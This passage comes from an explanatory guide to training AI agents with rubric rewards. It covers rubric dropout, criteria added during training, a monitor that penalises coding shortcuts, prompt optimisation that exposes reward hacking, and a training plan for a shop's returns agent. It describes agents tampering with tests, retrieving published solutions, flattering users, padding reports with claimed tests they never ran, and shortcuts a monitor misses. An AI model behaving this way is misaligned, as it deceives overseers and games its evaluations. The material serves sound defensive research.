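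Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, in the medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, is based on only the second run of each kind. Averaged over both runs, that gain is about 0.9 points.

### Rubrics that change during training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. A developer can repair some omissions before training, as Haocheng Yang and colleagues do with RubricArmor, but a model in training may develop habits that nobody foresaw. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria as training goes on, as the developers of DR Tulu also did. For each question:

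1. The current model writes several answers, and a control model writes the same number. The control is either the starting model or the model from the previous step.
2. Another model compares the answers in pairs, usually eight, and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into new criteria with weights, and a further pass removes duplicates. About eight criteria remain.
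4. The judge marks the current model's answers against the old and new criteria together, and training uses that score.

One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers shows that the rubric should discourage irrelevant facts and reward explaining that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

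For the shop, the comparison might show that the agent's newer reports all end with the same paragraph of caveats. A new criterion could then require the agent to name at least one affected figure for each caveat.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If a rubric lacks two criteria with weights 3 and 2, adding the first lowers that limit by 60%. The proof assumes that the user cares about the added criterion, which may not be true of one a model suggests.

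In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 questions with human-written rubrics. Adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over using those rubrics unchanged, measured on held-out questions and several public benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. The researchers kept the evaluation rubrics for the held-out questions fixed. This matters because a training score loses its meaning over time if its criteria keep changing.

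The extra comparisons take time and money at every step. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves a separate rubric for each question, and its cost similarly grows with the number of rounds. Its comparisons also rely on a model that may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code. The same would apply to reports like the shop's. If the model rates a confident explanation above a correct one, it will write that preference into the rubric.

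### Scoring how the agent got there

All these methods evaluate the work the agent hands in. The behaviour monitor from *The Verification Horizon* also checks how a coding agent produced it. Before training, the Qwen Team had removed later fixes from the project histories and switched off network access where a task didn't need it. This seems to have stopped some kinds of cheating from helping. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average. But attempts in which the agent retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall.

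The monitor records the agent's commands, network accesses and file changes, and looks for patterns that suggest an illegitimate shortcut. Training penalises any attempt in which it finds one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a new sample of attempts, concentrating on those that passed or triggered the monitor. If it finds a recurring new shortcut, the team adds the pattern to the monitor. These updates are needed because a better policy may find shortcuts that no earlier version used.

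The table compares the unmonitored coding model described earlier with one trained under the monitor, averaged over the same three benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model about eight points worse.

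The same monitor that shaped the training also decides which passes count as clean, so the rise in clean passes is not an independent measure. A pass that uses a shortcut the monitor can't recognise is counted as clean. The rise may also overstate the gain in ability, since the unmonitored model might have been able to solve some problems without its shortcuts. Human reviewers could test the result by reading a sample of clean passes from both models. Until then, the figures show that the agent stopped using the shortcuts the monitor recognises, but only suggest that it became better at honest work.

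These tasks also have tests, so the monitor only had to identify illegitimate passes. For the shop's report, a monitor could catch false claims about tests, but not a wrong conclusion. Inoculation prompting addresses a different risk, that shortcuts in training will teach the agent to misbehave elsewhere.

### Optimising the prompt instead of the weights

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in billions of numbers that nobody can read. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and optimise its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each task. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested whether this makes exploits easier to spot.

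They used a method called GEPA. One model attempts a batch of tasks with the current prompt, and a second, stronger model reads the attempts and their scores and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on separate tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates. It then picks another candidate to improve, favouring prompts that do best on many tasks.

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with flawed rewards:

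- **Hinted questions:** half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to that answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy:** simulated users asked about delusional beliefs. The model earned reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI, but for sensible answers to users who were sceptical of it.
- **Word chains:** the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The judge read the criticism, so an honest model risked a lower score.

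When the model exploited the reward, an AI judge checked whether the system prompt described the exploit. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model by reinforcement learning and had the judge check its written reasoning for the exploit. Among the models that exploited the word-chain reward most often, the prompt described the exploit in 93% of cases, and the reasoning did in 1%. One prompt told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt.

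Biddulph and Carroll got the 93% from runs in which they had asked the prompt-writing model to look for exploits. Only one run without that request learned to exploit the word-chain reward often, and its prompts revealed the exploit in 32% of cases. For targeted sycophancy, the result depends partly on the judge. The written reasoning revealed the exploit in 45% of cases among the worst offenders, but they estimate that a newer judge would have put this at about 75%. They expect that the prompts would still reveal the exploit more often than the reasoning.

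A developer can also delete the harmful instructions. In the word-chain runs, a model told which exploit to remove cut the exploit's rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. Given a general definition of reward hacking instead, the same model lowered the rate only to 43%, because it did not flag an instruction to leave out criticism. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

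Reinforcement learning took roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to converge as prompt optimisation. But prompt optimisation usually earned less reward, and in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning. A single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information. It may also omit a bad habit the model already has, or encourage an exploit indirectly, for example by describing the model as a logic engine that works with a grading script. The study covers only exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so prompts may have less of an advantage on long agent tasks.

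The method may be most useful for testing a verifier before reinforcement learning starts. If a prompt optimised against the shop's judge tells the agent to list three alternative causes whether or not it has tested them, the developer has found a loophole in the judge without training a model to exploit it.

### A training plan for the shop's agent

Suppose a developer wants to train the returns agent for many shops and has collected 2,000 questions like the first owner's, each with its database. The developer uses 1,700 for training and 200 for checkpoints, and sets aside 100 for a final test.

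Before the run, the developer repairs the rubrics, then optimises a prompt against the judge for about 1,000 attempts and reads the result. If judging a report costs 41 cents, as it did for the banking tasks, judging these attempts adds about $410.

During training, a script checks the figures, and a rubric judge with access to the database and the query log marks the rest. A report earns credit for its diagnosis only if the cause, size and evidence are all right, and an unsupported claim cancels the whole score. The software never hides these criteria, but at each step it hides one of the other three, which cover alternative causes, limitations and the recommendation. Yang and colleagues tested this technique, called dropout, on rubrics with nearly 30 criteria on average, so its benefit here is uncertain. A monitor penalises reports that claim the agent ran a test when it didn't.

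The developer withholds some verifiers from training. A stronger judge from another company scores the checkpoints, once with the rubric and once without it. The developer also generates 100 artificial shops with known causes for their returns. It doesn't train the agent on these shops, because the agent might learn the quirks of the software that made them and the developer would lose its only check with an answer key. Two analysts stay out of the process until the run has stopped.

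Every 20 steps, the agent writes a report for each of the 200 checkpoint questions and each artificial shop. The table shows part of a hypothetical run.

| Reading | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 240 | Step 260 | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 | Not on this reading alone |
| Reference judge's score, with the rubric | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | At least 0.03 below its best at two checks in a row |
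| How often the reference judge prefers the new report to the starting model's, without the rubric | – | 61% | 64% | 57% | 52% | 10 points below its best |
| Artificial shops diagnosed correctly | 41% | 55% | 60% | 58% | 57% | 10 points below its best |
| Reports claiming a test that isn't in the query log | 6% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 3 points above the starting rate |
| Average length in words | 600 | 680 | 750 | 1,050 | 1,400 | Not automatically, but read some reports |

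The developer should also stop the run at once, whatever the scores, if the agent tries to open the rubric or alter the shop's records. The developer should then find out why it did so before continuing training.

At step 260, three readings reach their limits. The training judge's score is at its highest then. The three-point fall among the 100 artificial shops could easily be chance, so it would not have been enough on its own to raise an alarm. For this table, the reference judge searches the query log, because the training monitor would miss the same false claims here that it missed in training.

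The checks are affordable compared with the training. With 50 questions per step and 16 reports per question, judging 20 steps of training costs about $6,600. If the reference judge costs 20 times as much per report, scoring 200 reports once costs about $1,600. The developer could make the comparison without the rubric on a smaller sample, but the result would be noisier.

After stopping, the developer goes back to the checkpoint from step 200. The analysts each mark 30 of its reports and 30 from the starting model, without knowing which is which. At an hour per report, this takes 120 hours. The comparison would probably detect a rise in the share of good reports from 30% to 60%, but not from 30% to 40%.

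The developer then compares reports from steps 200 and 260 to see what the agent had started to exploit. The growing length and the false claims suggest that the agent was padding its reports with tests it hadn't run. After repairing the rubric or the monitor, the developer should resume from step 200, since the model from step 260 has already learned the habit.

Each time the developer repairs the process in response to the reference judge, the process also adapts a little to that judge. After several rounds, a good reference score is weaker evidence of quality than it was at first. The developer should therefore open the final 100 questions only once, when it plans no more changes, and have the analysts mark the answers.
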